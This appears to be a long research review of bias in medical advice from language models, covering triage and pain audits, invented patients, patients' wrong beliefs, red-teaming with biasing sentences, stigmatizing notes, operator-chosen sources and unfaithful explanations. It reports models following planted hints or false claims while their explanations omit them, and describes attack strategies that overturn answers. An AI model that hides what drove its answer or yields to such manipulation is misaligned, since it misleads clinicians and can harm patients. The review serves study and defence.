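Gemini's answers, by contrast, hardly ever changed when the prompt stayed the same, so the patient's identity did affect them. Much of this effect may have been a response to the names themselves, because replacing one name with another of the same gender and race, such as "Keisha" with "Aaliyah", changed 18.5% of its answers. Those runs used a different hosting service, so this figure isn't strictly comparable with the 11.7% in the table.

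### Chest pain, age and a bias that monitoring would miss

The gender gap was widest for chest pain. DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent in 91 chest-pain pairs and the man in 10, and Gemini's ratio was almost 5 to 1. Chance alone would almost never produce a split as uneven as DeepSeek's. There is a similar gap in doctors' care, where women with blocked heart arteries wait longer for evaluation than men and get less thorough tests.

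The disparity against women is larger among older patients in Gemini's answers, but among younger patients in research on heart attack deaths. Young and Matthews cite research on heart attacks in which women under 50 died in hospital more than twice as often as men of the same age, a gap that disappeared after 74. In Gemini's answers, the ratio of changes against women to changes against men was 0.91 for patients aged 18 to 44 and 2.13 for those over 65. An audit that tested only young women, the group doctors are known to treat worst, would have missed the disparity among older patients.

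A hospital could also miss DeepSeek's bias if it relied on a common safety check, which tests whether men and women with the same triage level are admitted equally often. DeepSeek passed this check, with the largest gap in admission rates at 1.3 percentage points. The check compares different patients who got the same level, while the audit compares the levels one patient would get as a man and as a woman.

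The size of the bias is similar to that found in earlier work. Guerra-Adames and colleagues, whose study is discussed in *EQUITRIAGE*, used more than 150,000 admissions at a hospital in Bordeaux and found that the same case got a less urgent score about 2.1% more often when the patient was a woman. Young and Matthews call their own effects substantially larger, but they compare ratios with a difference in rates. If the 2.1% is in percentage points, it falls between Gemini's 1.7 and DeepSeek's 4.4.

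None of the five models was good at triage. The most accurate, Gemini, assigned the same level as the nurse in 44% of cases and put 78% of the patients who needed resuscitation one level too low. The nurses' levels may be biased, and the nurses had seen the patients, while the models had only a few lines of text. Still, a hospital would have reason to reject these models for their inaccuracy alone, whether or not they showed gender bias.

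### The patients that models invent

In another kind of audit, researchers ask models to make up patients. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 write cases of 18 medical conditions in a US population. They worded the request ten ways and ran each wording 100 times for each condition and model, which produced 36,000 cases. They then compared the patients' race and gender with published US figures.

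Both models overrepresented Black patients in the cases they wrote. For the median condition, the Black share was 44 percentage points too high in o3-mini's cases and 31 points too high in DeepSeek-R1's. The excess was especially clear for conditions that people associate with Black patients, such as lupus and high blood pressure. At least one racial group's share was off by more than 20 points in 14 of the 18 conditions for o3-mini and 16 for DeepSeek-R1. For the median condition, the share of women was 27 points too low in o3-mini's cases and 23 points too low in DeepSeek-R1's. Both models tended to exaggerate the share of whichever gender was already in the majority.

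Docking and colleagues read 20 of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces and found that the model chose a patient's race because the disease was "more prevalent in" that group, but gave no figures. This reasoning confuses a group's risk with its share of patients. Suppose 13% of a population is Black, and Black people are twice as likely as everyone else to have a disease. They would make up 23% of the patients. A model that made every patient Black because the disease is more prevalent among Black people would overstate their share by 77 percentage points.

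An earlier study found the same problem in GPT-4, with a median excess of 15 points for Black patients. The newer reasoning models were no better and may have been worse, though the comparison is loose because the prompts differed. The study of the newer models also didn't test diagnosis or treatment. Its results matter directly to a medical school that uses a model to write teaching cases, but they don't show whether the same stereotypes affect advice about a real patient, whose race is already in the record.

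### Pain treatment

Doctors in the United States undertreat pain in Black and Hispanic patients, so pain is an obvious place to look for racial bias in language models. Young and Matthews, who also wrote *EQUITRIAGE*, looked for it in November 2026 and found almost none. Their second, larger study tested 17 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and others in 24 configurations, each pairing one model with one reasoning setting. The prompts either stated the patient's identity or implied it with a name, and the study again used a white man with the same case for comparison.

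Of the 1,386 comparisons, 25 had a p-value below 0.05, but none remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. Six remained significant under the less strict correction within a single configuration, and all six favored Black patients. The largest of these differences came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning on, which offered opioids to Black men and women about ten percentage points more often than to white men when the prompt stated the patient's race.

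The results are good evidence that there was no meaningful bias in the pain-rating task. All the differences in rating were small enough to count as equivalent within one point on the ten-point scale. On the 50 cases that a clinician wrote, 237 of 238 differences were equivalent within a quarter of a point.

The evidence on opioids is weaker. In a study the paper cites of emergency patients with abdominal pain, 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid, a gap of 11 points. The first study, with four models and six cases, could not exclude differences of about 20 points, so it could have missed an 11-point gap. In the second study, 229 of 238 comparisons on the clinician-written cases excluded a gap of more than ten points in how often the model offered an opioid. Only 170 excluded a gap of more than five, and the least certain comparison could exclude only gaps above about 16 points.

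Several features of the test also made bias harder to find:

- In all 50 clinician-written cases, the reference answer was to offer an opioid at the low dose. The test therefore couldn't show whether a model wrongly gives opioids to one group when it should withhold them.
- Nine of the 17 configurations that answered those cases offered the white man an opioid at least 95% of the time, leaving little room for anyone to get more.
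- The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, gave each of the six cases in the first study one fixed pain rating, whoever the patient was.
- The answers were short and in a fixed format. Longer notes, dialect, insurance status and free-text explanations went untested.

In an early pilot, when the case included the patient's own pain rating, the models copied it in 61% to 100% of their answers. Copying a rating requires no judgment, so these answers could not be used to test for bias. The researchers therefore replaced the ratings with descriptions of the patients' behavior.

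Google's Gemma 3 seemed to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than white men's. Almost all of the difference came from one of the two white men's names, Greg Baker, while patients called Todd Walsh got much the same ratings as everyone else. If Greg Baker had been the only name used for white men, the result would have looked like a bias against them.

The choice of model made far more difference than the patient's identity. The white man got the high opioid dose in 6% of Gemma 3's answers and 93% of Llama 3.2's. Copies of the same model also differed. A compressed copy of Gemma 3 on the researchers' own computer recommended the high dose 6% of the time, and a less compressed copy from an online service did so 31% of the time. The two copies also ran on different software with different prompt formats, so compression may not be the cause. A patient's treatment could depend on which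 copy a hospital uses, and neither the patient nor the doctor would see this in the answer.

### Homelessness, psychiatric history and addiction

The pain study tested only race and sex. Young and Matthews summarize a study of emergency triage that tested a wider range of patient characteristics. In that study, Jarrett and colleagues (2026) judged changes in priority against patients' outcomes, which helps to separate harmful changes from harmless or justified ones. Psychiatric history, homelessness, substance use, age and frequent visits to the emergency department led to harmful changes in priority, but race, language and insurance status did not.

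Checking the answers against outcomes is especially useful when a patient detail can be clinically relevant, because it can show whether the model gave that detail too much weight. For example, a history of drug use is a reason to consider certain infections, and a homeless patient may have nowhere safe to recover.

The results partly agree with the *Nature Medicine* audit, in which homelessness also changed the models' advice. The two seem to conflict on race, but they measured different things. A small shift toward recommending more urgent care for Black patients would count as a difference in an audit that compares recommendations, but might not count as harm in one that measures outcomes.

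Other details in a record can act as proxies for a patient's identity. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) tested 32 such details, each in a positive and a negative version, and reports that these details led to discriminatory triage. An audit that changes only race and sex would miss these effects.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement between studies disappears when the results are sorted by patient group and task. The clearest evidence of different answers concerns gender in triage, mental health referrals for LGBTQIA+ patients, and housing or psychiatric history. The clearest null results concern race and sex in pain assessment, and race in triage when researchers looked for harm. The pain study included no patients described as homeless or gay, so it doesn't contradict the audits that did.

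Results for sex differ between the two audits by Young and Matthews, likely because the tasks differed. In the pain study, the clinical case explained between 79% and 99% of the variation in each model's ratings of the clinician-written cases. A broken thigh bone is painful for any patient, so identity had little room to influence the rating. A few lines of text about chest pain leave more doubt about whether the cause is the heart, and the gender gap was largest in that judgment. The models also differed between the audits, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

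Newer models may also be less biased on some tasks. On the clinician-written pain cases, which come from the 2021 Q-Pain dataset, GPT-2 and GPT-3 originally showed significant differences between groups defined by race and gender. Five years later, the same cases produced no reliable racial or sex disparity of the kind seen in human care. Cameron Young and colleagues had already found no effect of race or sex on pain ratings or opioid recommendations when they gave GPT-4 and Gemini 40 real cases. Training models to follow instructions and avoid offensive answers probably contributed to the improvement, although the test methods also changed. Invented patients show no such improvement, so progress on one task may not carry over to another.

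The pain study found no disadvantage for patients with Black or Hispanic names either, so how the prompt conveys identity explains less than one might expect. The slight tilt toward Black patients was weaker with names, which would fit with the models reacting to the word "Black" itself. The *Nature Medicine* audit used explicit descriptions, so its results may partly reflect models' reactions to labels that a doctor would rarely type, such as a patient's sexuality in a question about a cough.

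Some of the remaining conflict is statistical. Young and Matthews cite a study in which adding a demographic description changed 20.3% of six models' answers to medical exam questions. Without an instability floor for the same models and questions, nobody can tell how much of that change is bias. When a study runs many tests, reporting only the few significant results can also mislead. The pain study's 25 low p-values, reported alone, could have looked like evidence of bias in opioid prescribing.

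### Patients who belong to several groups

In *EQUITRIAGE*, the gender gap also varied with the patient's race. DeepSeek's ratio of changes against women to changes against men was 2.79 among Hispanic patients and 1.92 among Black patients. A single average would have hidden this difference, but the groups differ in size and the study doesn't establish that the difference is more than chance.

In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) examined combinations of sex and race in emergency triage. Language models handled missing data and unfamiliar patients better than older machine-learning methods, but also showed gaps between combinations of sex and race.

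Combinations matter for social class too, because income, education and insurance usually go together. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of Chinese models, varied all three independently, along with sex and ethnicity. This gave 32 versions of each of 19 cases, and the researchers ran every version 25 times. This design can show whether a model responds to low income itself or to the lack of insurance that often comes with it. The study also uses categories that fit China, such as Han or minority ethnicity, whereas most of the other audits use American ones.

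### Old models and simulated patients

Several of the best-known findings are based on models that few people still use. The nine models in the *Nature Medicine* audit predate its publication in April 2025. Research that found higher projected costs and longer hospital stays for white patients tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Omiye and colleagues documented race-based myths in the answers of chatbots from 2023.

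Researchers have retested only some of these findings on newer models. They no longer found bias in the pain cases, but still found it in the invented-patient test. The sixfold difference in mental health referrals most needs retesting, since neither *EQUITRIAGE* nor the pain study covered referrals. Even the pain study is only partly up to date. It included Beam, an open model released in October 2026, but the Anthropic and Google models it tested, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were older and cheaper ones.

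Evidence from real care is even scarcer. Half the cases in the *Nature Medicine* audit and all of those in *EQUITRIAGE* came from real patients, but the models received them only as text, after the event. Research in individual specialties has mostly used invented patients. *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025) used simulated clinic cases, and *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026) used 100 synthetic ones. *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases in the Content and Quality*, an audit of nursing plans, was also a simulation.

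None of these audits followed a patient whose doctor had read the model's answer. A doctor might overrule a biased recommendation or accept it because it confirms their own bias, with very different effects on patients. The rates don't transfer to a hospital either. To get enough severe cases, *EQUITRIAGE* drew 16.8% of its patients from the most urgent level, compared with 5.9% in the hospital's records. Multiplying DeepSeek's 4.4 points by a hospital's yearly visits would therefore not give the number of women the model would place too low in the queue.

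## Can wording, framing and the choice of sources bias an answer?

A language model's medical advice can change even when the patient's condition stays the same. Researchers have changed it by simulating a patient who insists on a wrong diagnosis, adding one sentence of opinion to a case, altering the tone of a message and rewording a doctor's notes. In one experiment, a patient's mistaken belief cut the most sensitive model's diagnostic accuracy from 64% to 25%. The documents and instructions given to a system can also skew its answers, but outsiders rarely control them and so have trouble measuring the effect.

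### Anchoring, confirmation, recency and authority

Psychologists have names for common errors in human judgment, and researchers now test language models for the same patterns. Four of them could push the chest-pain answer toward a strained muscle:

- Anchoring means giving too much weight to the first idea. The doctor's message opens with "probably a pulled muscle", and the answer stays close to that despite the smoking and the exertion.
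- Confirmation bias means favoring facts that fit an existing belief. The answer dwells on the lifting and twisting and passes over the blood pressure.
- Recency bias means overrating what happened lately. The doctor mentions that the last three patients with chest pain all had muscle strains.
- Deference to authority means accepting a view because of who holds it. The doctor adds that a senior consultant thinks the pain is muscular.

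The words "pulled muscle" in a prompt can make a model more likely to write about pulled muscles, so it can produce these patterns without anything like human psychology.

Some of these changes are reasonable, because a consultant's opinion is evidence. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the man's heart is the cause, and that the consultant says "muscular" in 90% of muscular cases and 30% of heart cases. After the consultant says "muscular", the chance of a heart problem falls to 0.06/(0.06 + 0.72), or about 8%, which is still high enough to justify an ECG and a troponin test. A model could reasonably sound less worried after reading the consultant's view, but it should still recommend the tests. The three earlier patients provide almost no evidence about this one.

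### Patients who have already decided what is wrong

In June 2026, Zuo, Wan and Wang measured what happens when a patient arrives with a firm but wrong diagnosis (*Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*). They started from 1,273 medical licensing questions with four options each. For each question, a model picked the wrong option that a patient could most plausibly believe. GPT-4o mini then played both a neutral patient, who gave a full and balanced account, and a biased patient, who believed the wrong option, stressed the facts that fitted it and played down those that didn't.

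The model under test talked with the patient for three rounds and then chose an option, without access to the exam text. In a second setup, the same model held the conversation, but o1-mini, an OpenAI model built for step-by-step reasoning, read the transcript and made the diagnosis. The table shows the percentage of correct diagnoses.

| Model talking to the patient | Neutral patient | Biased patient | Loss (points) | Neutral, o1-mini diagnosing | Biased, o1-mini diagnosing | Loss (points) |
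|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3 | 73.8 | 8.5 | 85.2 | 72.8 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8 | 65.8 | 7.0 | 81.0 | 75.5 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.5 | 47.5 | 22.0 | 77.8 | 67.2 | 10.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0 | 48.5 | 19.5 | 78.5 | 67.3 | 11.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0 | 25.0 | 39.0 | 78.5 | 63.7 | 14.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3 | 35.5 | 25.8 | 78.3 | 65.8 | 12.5 |

When the patient believed a wrong answer, GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than guessing. Of its errors, 81% matched the patient's belief, compared with 47% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Zuo and colleagues compare these figures with the one-third expected if errors were spread evenly across the three wrong options. That baseline is probably too low, because they deliberately gave the patient the most tempting wrong option, which would attract extra errors even if the patient hadn't favored it. This could explain part of Gemini's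 47%, but is unlikely to explain GPT-3.5's 81%.

Lowering the temperature didn't help, and Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B lost up to 13.3 more points at a low setting. This makes sense if the patient's story had already made the wrong answer the model's most likely output.

Changing the instructions helped only a little. Telling the model to consider all relevant medical aspects raised accuracy with biased patients by 2.5 to 5.5 points in all six models. Telling it to look out for the patient's bias changed accuracy by −2.5 to +7.8 points. Asking it to separate objective facts from subjective ones lowered accuracy in four of the six models.

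Handing the diagnosis to o1-mini raised accuracy with biased patients by about 10 to 39 points for every model except GPT-4o. Zuo and colleagues calculate that this recovered roughly 90% to 140% of the accuracy those five models had lost. But much of the gain came from using a stronger model, since o1-mini was also better at diagnosing neutral patients. Bias still lowered accuracy by 5.5 to 14.8 points, and for GPT-4o the drop was larger than without o1-mini.

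When o1-mini held the conversations itself, a biased patient lowered its score by only 2.1 points. The drop was larger when it read another model's transcript, which suggests that the transcript carried the patient's bias. A patient who pastes a long chat into a second chatbot may therefore not get an independent opinion.

These losses are probably larger than in most real conversations, because the simulated patient held one wrong belief throughout and used medical terms such as "a bulging disc impinging on a lumbar spinal nerve". Real patients are often vaguer and may change their minds. The models also date from 2024 or earlier. o1-mini's small loss suggests that newer reasoning models would resist wrong beliefs better, though that needs testing.

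### A test built to find the worst case

Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. In *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025) automated red-teaming and used it on 15 models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Their bias test had 415 items, each with a clinical note, the patient's own account and a question about risk, urgency or treatment.

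Each model first answered the original item. An attacking program, itself a language model, then rewrote the prompt to make the answer change, using four strategies:

- Cognitive-bias priming added one sentence after the note, such as an appeal to authority, to a recent case or to what everyone else does. It changed 81.1% of answers.
- Emotional rewriting made the patient sound angry, anxious or cheerful, and changed 24.1%.
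- Identity changes altered details such as ethnicity, housing or income, and changed 24.0%.
- Linguistic rewriting put the patient's account into slang, limited English, Spanish or another style, and changed 23.9%.

The advice changed 81% of the time under test conditions designed to change it, so an ordinary doctor who mentions a consultant's opinion should expect it to change less often. Physicians selected 304 of the items from an existing dataset as the most likely to expose unfairness, and clinicians wrote the other 111 to provoke as much bias as possible while staying realistic. The attacker also saw the model's first answer and chose the sentence most likely to overturn it.

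How often a biasing sentence changes a model's answer can depend on whether someone writes it by chance or picks it to mislead. As an invented example, suppose there are six kinds of biasing sentence, and each changes the answer in a quarter of cases, independently of the others. A doctor who happens to write one of them would get a changed answer 25% of the time. An attacker who could always pick a sentence that works, if there is one, would change the same model's answer in 82% of cases (1 − 0.75⁶).

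The gap between priming and the other three strategies is more informative, because the attacker had the same advantages in all four. It suggests that an explicit opinion about the case affects these models' answers far more than the patient's mood, identity or writing style. Part of this difference may be reasonable, as with the consultant, since an opinion can carry information that a rude tone usually doesn't. Ordinary instability may also account for some of the changes behind the figures near 24%.

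Pan and colleagues suggest that models have learned to ignore such cues in exam questions but not in open clinical cases. This is hard to reconcile with their report that a similar strategy, which they call cognitive bait, was highly effective in both formats.

### Typos, tone and missing gender markers

Patients also write in different ways without trying to influence anyone. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) examined how such clinically irrelevant differences change a model's recommendations. They used 61 cancer cases with patient messages and 147 health questions from Reddit, leaving out conditions that depend on a patient's sex. They then altered the texts in nine ways, from adding typos and extra spaces to making the tone more dramatic.

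Four models answered the messages, including GPT-4 and two versions of Meta's Llama 3. The researchers checked whether each answer advised the patient to manage the problem at home, visit a clinic, or get further tests or other resources. The table gives the increases for advice about managing at home, compared with the original messages and averaged over models and datasets.

| Change to the message | Advice about managing at home changed | Advice shifted toward less care |
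|---|---|---|
| Dramatic, colorful language | 12.9% | 6.5% |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8% | 3.0% |
| Patient's gender swapped | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Gender markers removed | 7.4% | 3.1% |
| Typos | 7.0% | 1.0% (not significant) |

Typos changed the advice almost as often as swapping the patient's gender did, but of the two, only the gender swap clearly pushed it toward less care. Errors from recommending too little care still rose significantly with all five changes, by between 1.8% (typos) and 5.9% (colorful language).

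The models also made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients when the text contained extra spaces. MIT's *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reports that such changes led the models to wrongly advise more women against seeking care.

Typos and extra spaces don't change a message's meaning, but a change in tone may. Llama 3 8B, a small model, wrote the uncertain and dramatic versions, and some of its rewrites may have altered the symptoms as well as the style. A man who writes "I think my chest might feel a bit tight?" has also given a weaker report than one who writes "my chest is tight". The tested models had to advise on the message as written, whereas a doctor would ask a follow-up question.

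### One sentence in a doctor's note

A doctor's wording can have the same effect as a patient's. In *Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), clinical experts wrote neutral notes about patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis (scarring of the liver) and fibromyalgia (widespread pain that no lab test can confirm). The researchers then replaced up to 21 phrases with stigmatizing ones that expressed doubt, blame or contempt. To express doubt, for example, they changed "still has 10/10 pain" to "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10.'" They kept the vital signs and lab results the same.

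Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose among four plans for each patient. The least intensive plan scored 0, the most intensive scored 100, and the two in between scored 50. All nine models shifted toward less intensive care when the notes contained stigmatizing language. A single stigmatizing sentence was enough for a statistically significant shift, and the effect grew as the number of sentences rose to seven. Language of doubt lowered treatment scores the most, and the patient with fibromyalgia had the largest shift toward less intensive care. In the chest-pain case, an example of language of doubt would be a note that the man "claims" his chest is tight.

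The study also varied the patients' names, ages, genders and other personal details, which affected the answers far less than the wording did. Similarly, the pain audit by Young and Matthews found that recent models hardly responded to race or sex. A hospital that removed race from its notes could therefore leave a larger source of bias, the wording, in place.

The study's design leaves the size of the effect uncertain. The researchers tested only one basic case per condition, in 128 versions with different personal details, so the results might differ for other cases. The score measures how intensive the care is, not whether it is right. For example, the largest dose of hydromorphone, a strong opioid, received the full 100 points for the sickle cell patient.

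Some of the paired phrases also differ in content. The neutral note said that a patient had eight to ten pain crises a year and typically needed opioids for them, while the stigmatizing one said that he was "narcotic dependent and in our ED frequently". The second phrase is insulting and leaves out the reason for the visits, so a model given this note also had less information.

Huang and colleagues tried two remedies on the most affected model for each condition. Letting the model reason at length before answering reduced the bias but didn't remove it. Having the model first rewrite the note in neutral terms worked less well, even when it was given definitions of what to look for. They conclude that the models are poor at identifying the language that influences them.

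### Guidelines from another country, questions in another language

The choice between correct guidelines can also bias an answer. In 2024 the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended breast screening every two years from the age of 40. Britain's National Health Service invites women every three years from the age of 50. A 45-year-old woman in Leeds who got the American advice would think she should have started screening five years ago. The answer could quote a genuine guideline accurately, and she would have no reason to suspect a problem unless the answer named the country.

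The language of a question could have a similar effect. A model may have learned from different medical texts in Spanish than in English, and retrieval may fetch different documents. The red-teaming study included Chinese and Spanish, but its figure of 23.9% combines them with five other rewrites, such as slang and rudeness, so it doesn't isolate the effect of language. Testing this properly would mean asking the same questions in several languages, naming the patient's country in each, and comparing the changes in the answers with the instability floor. If the country isn't named, a different answer in Spanish might reflect a sensible guess about where the patient lives.

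False documents are a more obvious danger. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes fake papers about an invented disease. One of the papers stated that it was entirely made up. Within weeks, chatbots were mentioning the disease to users who described their symptoms. The article also cites a study in the *Lancet* in which the most reliable chatbot accepted more than 10% of fabricated claims and the worst accepted more than half.

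### Documents and instructions that the operator chooses

The organization that runs a chatbot can shape its answers by adding instructions to every question, usually without users seeing them, and by choosing which documents the system searches. A clinic could tell its chatbot to avoid unnecessary emergency referrals, or give it a guideline on muscle pain and none on heart attacks. The man with chest pain might then get a well-cited answer about strained muscles. The doctor could check the citation but would not see that the heart attack guideline was missing.

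The US government's America.gov chatbot is a public example of a system with restricted sources. The government launched it on September 29, 2026, promising that it would answer only from official government sources. Kinnard, Rugaber and Weissert (2026), in *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements*, reported that its answers began to change during the launch event. It had said that official sources showed no fraud large enough to change the 2020 election, but then replied that it couldn't answer "political questions". According to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), it was unclear whether the administration had altered the settings. Answers to health questions could change just as quickly, and users would have no way to tell whether new instructions, new documents or a new model had caused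 the change.

Answers based on official sources can contradict the officials in charge. President Trump had said that the United States required 72 injections for children. When Popular Information tested the America.gov chatbot, it contradicted him and explained that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) issues guidance for clinicians (*Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, 2026).

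Restricting a chatbot to official pages makes its answers depend on whatever those pages currently contain. In November 2025 the CDC changed its website to suggest that vaccines might cause autism (Techdirt, *Clown Show*, 2025). Large studies have found no such link. *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance* (Brown, 2026) reports that many pediatricians feel they can no longer send families to the CDC for trustworthy information. A chatbot that summarized the altered page faithfully would repeat its suggestion with a real government citation.

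Gounder (2026), in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, put 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects to the site for CBS News and found both right and wrong answers. The site's health answers cite agencies under Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, so the choice of sources could have biased them. The trial can't show how much it did, because a wrong answer might come from a bad page, a hidden instruction or a model that misread a good page. Separating these causes would require running the same model with the same instructions on two sets of documents, asking each question many times and comparing the answers. Only the operator can do that on the real system, so an outsider would have to build a copy.

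## Do a model's explanations show what drove its answer?

A model's explanation often does not show what drove its answer. In recent experiments, language models changed their answers to medical questions to match a planted hint or false claim, and many of their explanations did not mention the hint or claim. The reasoning trace that a model writes before its answer reveals more, but the leading providers withhold the full trace, so a hospital usually sees only the final response.

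An explanation is faithful if it reflects what drove the answer. It can be medically sound but unfaithful, like the muscle-strain explanation in the chest-pain case, which left out the effect of the patient's race.

### Three ways to test an explanation

Researchers have no list of a model's real reasons to compare with the stated ones. Instead they change something and see what happens to the answer and the explanation. There are three standard tests:

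- Insert a cue, such as a hint or a false claim, into the prompt. If the answer moves toward the cue, check whether the explanation mentions it.
- Edit the reasoning. Delete or alter part of the trace, let the model continue from there, and see whether the answer moves.
- Edit the case. Change a fact about the patient and check whether the new reasoning takes the change into account.

### Wrong hints on exam questions

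Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave three commercial models 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They then added a line pointing to a wrong option, such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B".

| Model | Correct without a hint | Followed the wrong hint | Explanation mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 74% | Almost never |
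| Claude Opus 4.1 | 86% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 85% | Almost never |

Claude's explanations were the most open about the hint, but Claude followed it about as often as the other models. With only 100 questions, the differences in the third column could be due to chance.

Following a line labeled "Hint" might be reasonable, since hints in exams are usually true. The high rates therefore don't show that a stray remark in a doctor's message would have the same effect. The failure to mention the hint is harder to excuse, because a reader who sees only the explanation would think the model had reached the answer from the patient's symptoms.

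*MedOmni-45°* (2025), a set of medical reasoning tests, scores seven models on accuracy, resistance to misleading hints, and whether their reasoning acknowledges those hints. Afolabi and colleagues, summarizing the results, report that no model combined safety with performance.

In another experiment, Afolabi and colleagues asked each model for up to five reasoning steps, each with an exact quote from the question. They then blanked out one quote at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. They took this as a sign that most of the stated steps had not driven the answer.

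The researchers removed text from the question and left the reasoning trace unchanged, so the experiment tests whether the answer depends on each quoted fact. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) incorrectly describes this as removing steps from the reasoning.

A sound diagnosis would also produce a low figure when several facts support it. Blanking out the chest-pain patient's smoking, for example, should still leave enough reason for an ECG. Jiang and colleagues similarly point out that removing one step can't show whether the step was unnecessary or repeated information found elsewhere.

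Afolabi and colleagues also found that removing text corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it made right ones wrong. However, GPT-5 had only eight wrong answers to correct, and average accuracy fell slightly for all three models when text was missing.

### False medical claims

*MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tests false claims that give a medical reason for choosing an option, such as an invented guideline threshold, whereas a hint only names the option. The benchmark has 10,932 questions, and its main test adds one false claim supporting one wrong option.

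Average accuracy across 11 model configurations fell from 71.1% to 38.0%, and 51.5% of previously correct answers became wrong. Claims presented as a guideline or hospital document overturned 69.5% of correct answers, plain statements 65.2%, and claims attributed to the patient only 18.5%. Patients had much more influence in Zuo and colleagues' simulated consultations, probably because those patients also shaped the whole account of their symptoms.

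Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce failures. A higher reasoning setting lowered GPT-5.4's failure rate from 39.6% to 36.1% but raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's from 37.5% to 54.0%. Warning the models that the added context might be false lowered the rate by 10 to 14 percentage points in the three models tested. On a set of especially hard questions, web search cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's failure rate from 81.5% to 16.1%, though Flash-Lite still failed 40.7% of the time with search.

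A panel of clinicians, clinical students and researchers reviewed 89 responses to questions with false claims. They judged that 34 (38%) were wrong, relied on the false claim and could cause serious harm. About 84% of the reviewed responses were wrong, compared with 62% of answers in the main test, so the 38% figure is not an estimate for all misled models, let alone for ordinary use.

### Fabricated evidence and bare assertions

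*MedMisBench* measures whether a false claim changes a model's answer, but not whether a reader could tell that it did. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) used 8,627 of the benchmark's questions to check whether the models' text mentioned the claim.

They compared two kinds of cue that pointed to the same wrong option. One was the benchmark's fabricated evidence, such as a claim that new guidelines had cut the minimum length of a manic episode to five days. The other was an assertion with no medical content, such as "The clinical guideline states that the correct answer is B."

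The researchers tested two open models whose full reasoning traces anyone can read, DeepSeek's small R1-14B and OpenAI's larger gpt-oss-120b. The third model, GPT-5.4, shows users only its response. The table shows how often the models chose the wrong option and how often their responses mentioned the cue.

| Model | Wrong option, no cue | Wrong option, fabricated evidence | Wrong option, bare assertion | Response mentioned the evidence | Response mentioned the assertion |
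|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B | 12.0% | 62.8% | 73.4% | 90% | 27% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.1% | 42.6% | 62.3% | 46% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.2% | 21.5% | 48.6% | 48% | 13% |

The bare assertion changed every model's answers more than the fabricated evidence did, and responses mentioned it less. GPT-5.4 was the least affected, but it still chose the asserted wrong option almost half the time. When the assertion was attributed to the patient, GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option only 4 percentage points more often than with no cue, compared with 71 points more often when it was attributed to an authority.

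Random variation can't explain these results. When Linzmayer and Elhadad reran R1-14B without a cue on questions it had first answered correctly, 20.5% of the new answers were wrong, but only 5.2% matched the option that the cue would have named. With the assertion in the prompt, 86.0% did. A simple count of overturned answers, like the one in *MedMisBench*, can therefore include many that would have changed anyway.

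In a subset of 1,153 questions whose cues named no source, the cue appeared in 81% to 98% of the two open models' traces and in 7% to 90% of responses across all three models. In a single run of gpt-oss-120b, the cue could therefore appear in the trace but not in the response that a doctor would read.

Another language model, GPT-4.1, judged each text by a lenient standard. It counted fabricated evidence as mentioned even when the text repeated it as established fact. A response that stated as fact that the threshold is now five days would pass, even though a doctor reading it would not learn that the false claim came from the prompt.

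A response that doesn't mention the cue may have either followed it or disregarded it. When the cue was an assertion, 61% to 88% of the responses that didn't mention it had adopted the wrong option. When the cue was fabricated evidence, only 2% to 15% had, because most of those responses had disregarded it. A doctor who doesn't know what is in the prompt can't tell which happened.

### When the cue enters the reasoning

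Some traces never mentioned the cue although the answer followed it. To find out where in such a trace the influence appears, Linzmayer and Elhadad ran an experiment on 40 of them from R1-14B, 20 for each kind of cue:

1. They cut the trace off after a certain number of sentences.
2. They attached the part they had kept to the same question, this time without the cue.
3. They let the model finish 30 times and counted how often it chose the wrong option.
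4. They repeated this with cuts at every fourth sentence.

The new prompt contains no cue, so any pull toward the wrong option must come from the sentences kept from the original trace. When the original cue was fabricated evidence, the chance of choosing the wrong option reached 50% after 35% of the typical trace, compared with 72% when the cue was a bare assertion.

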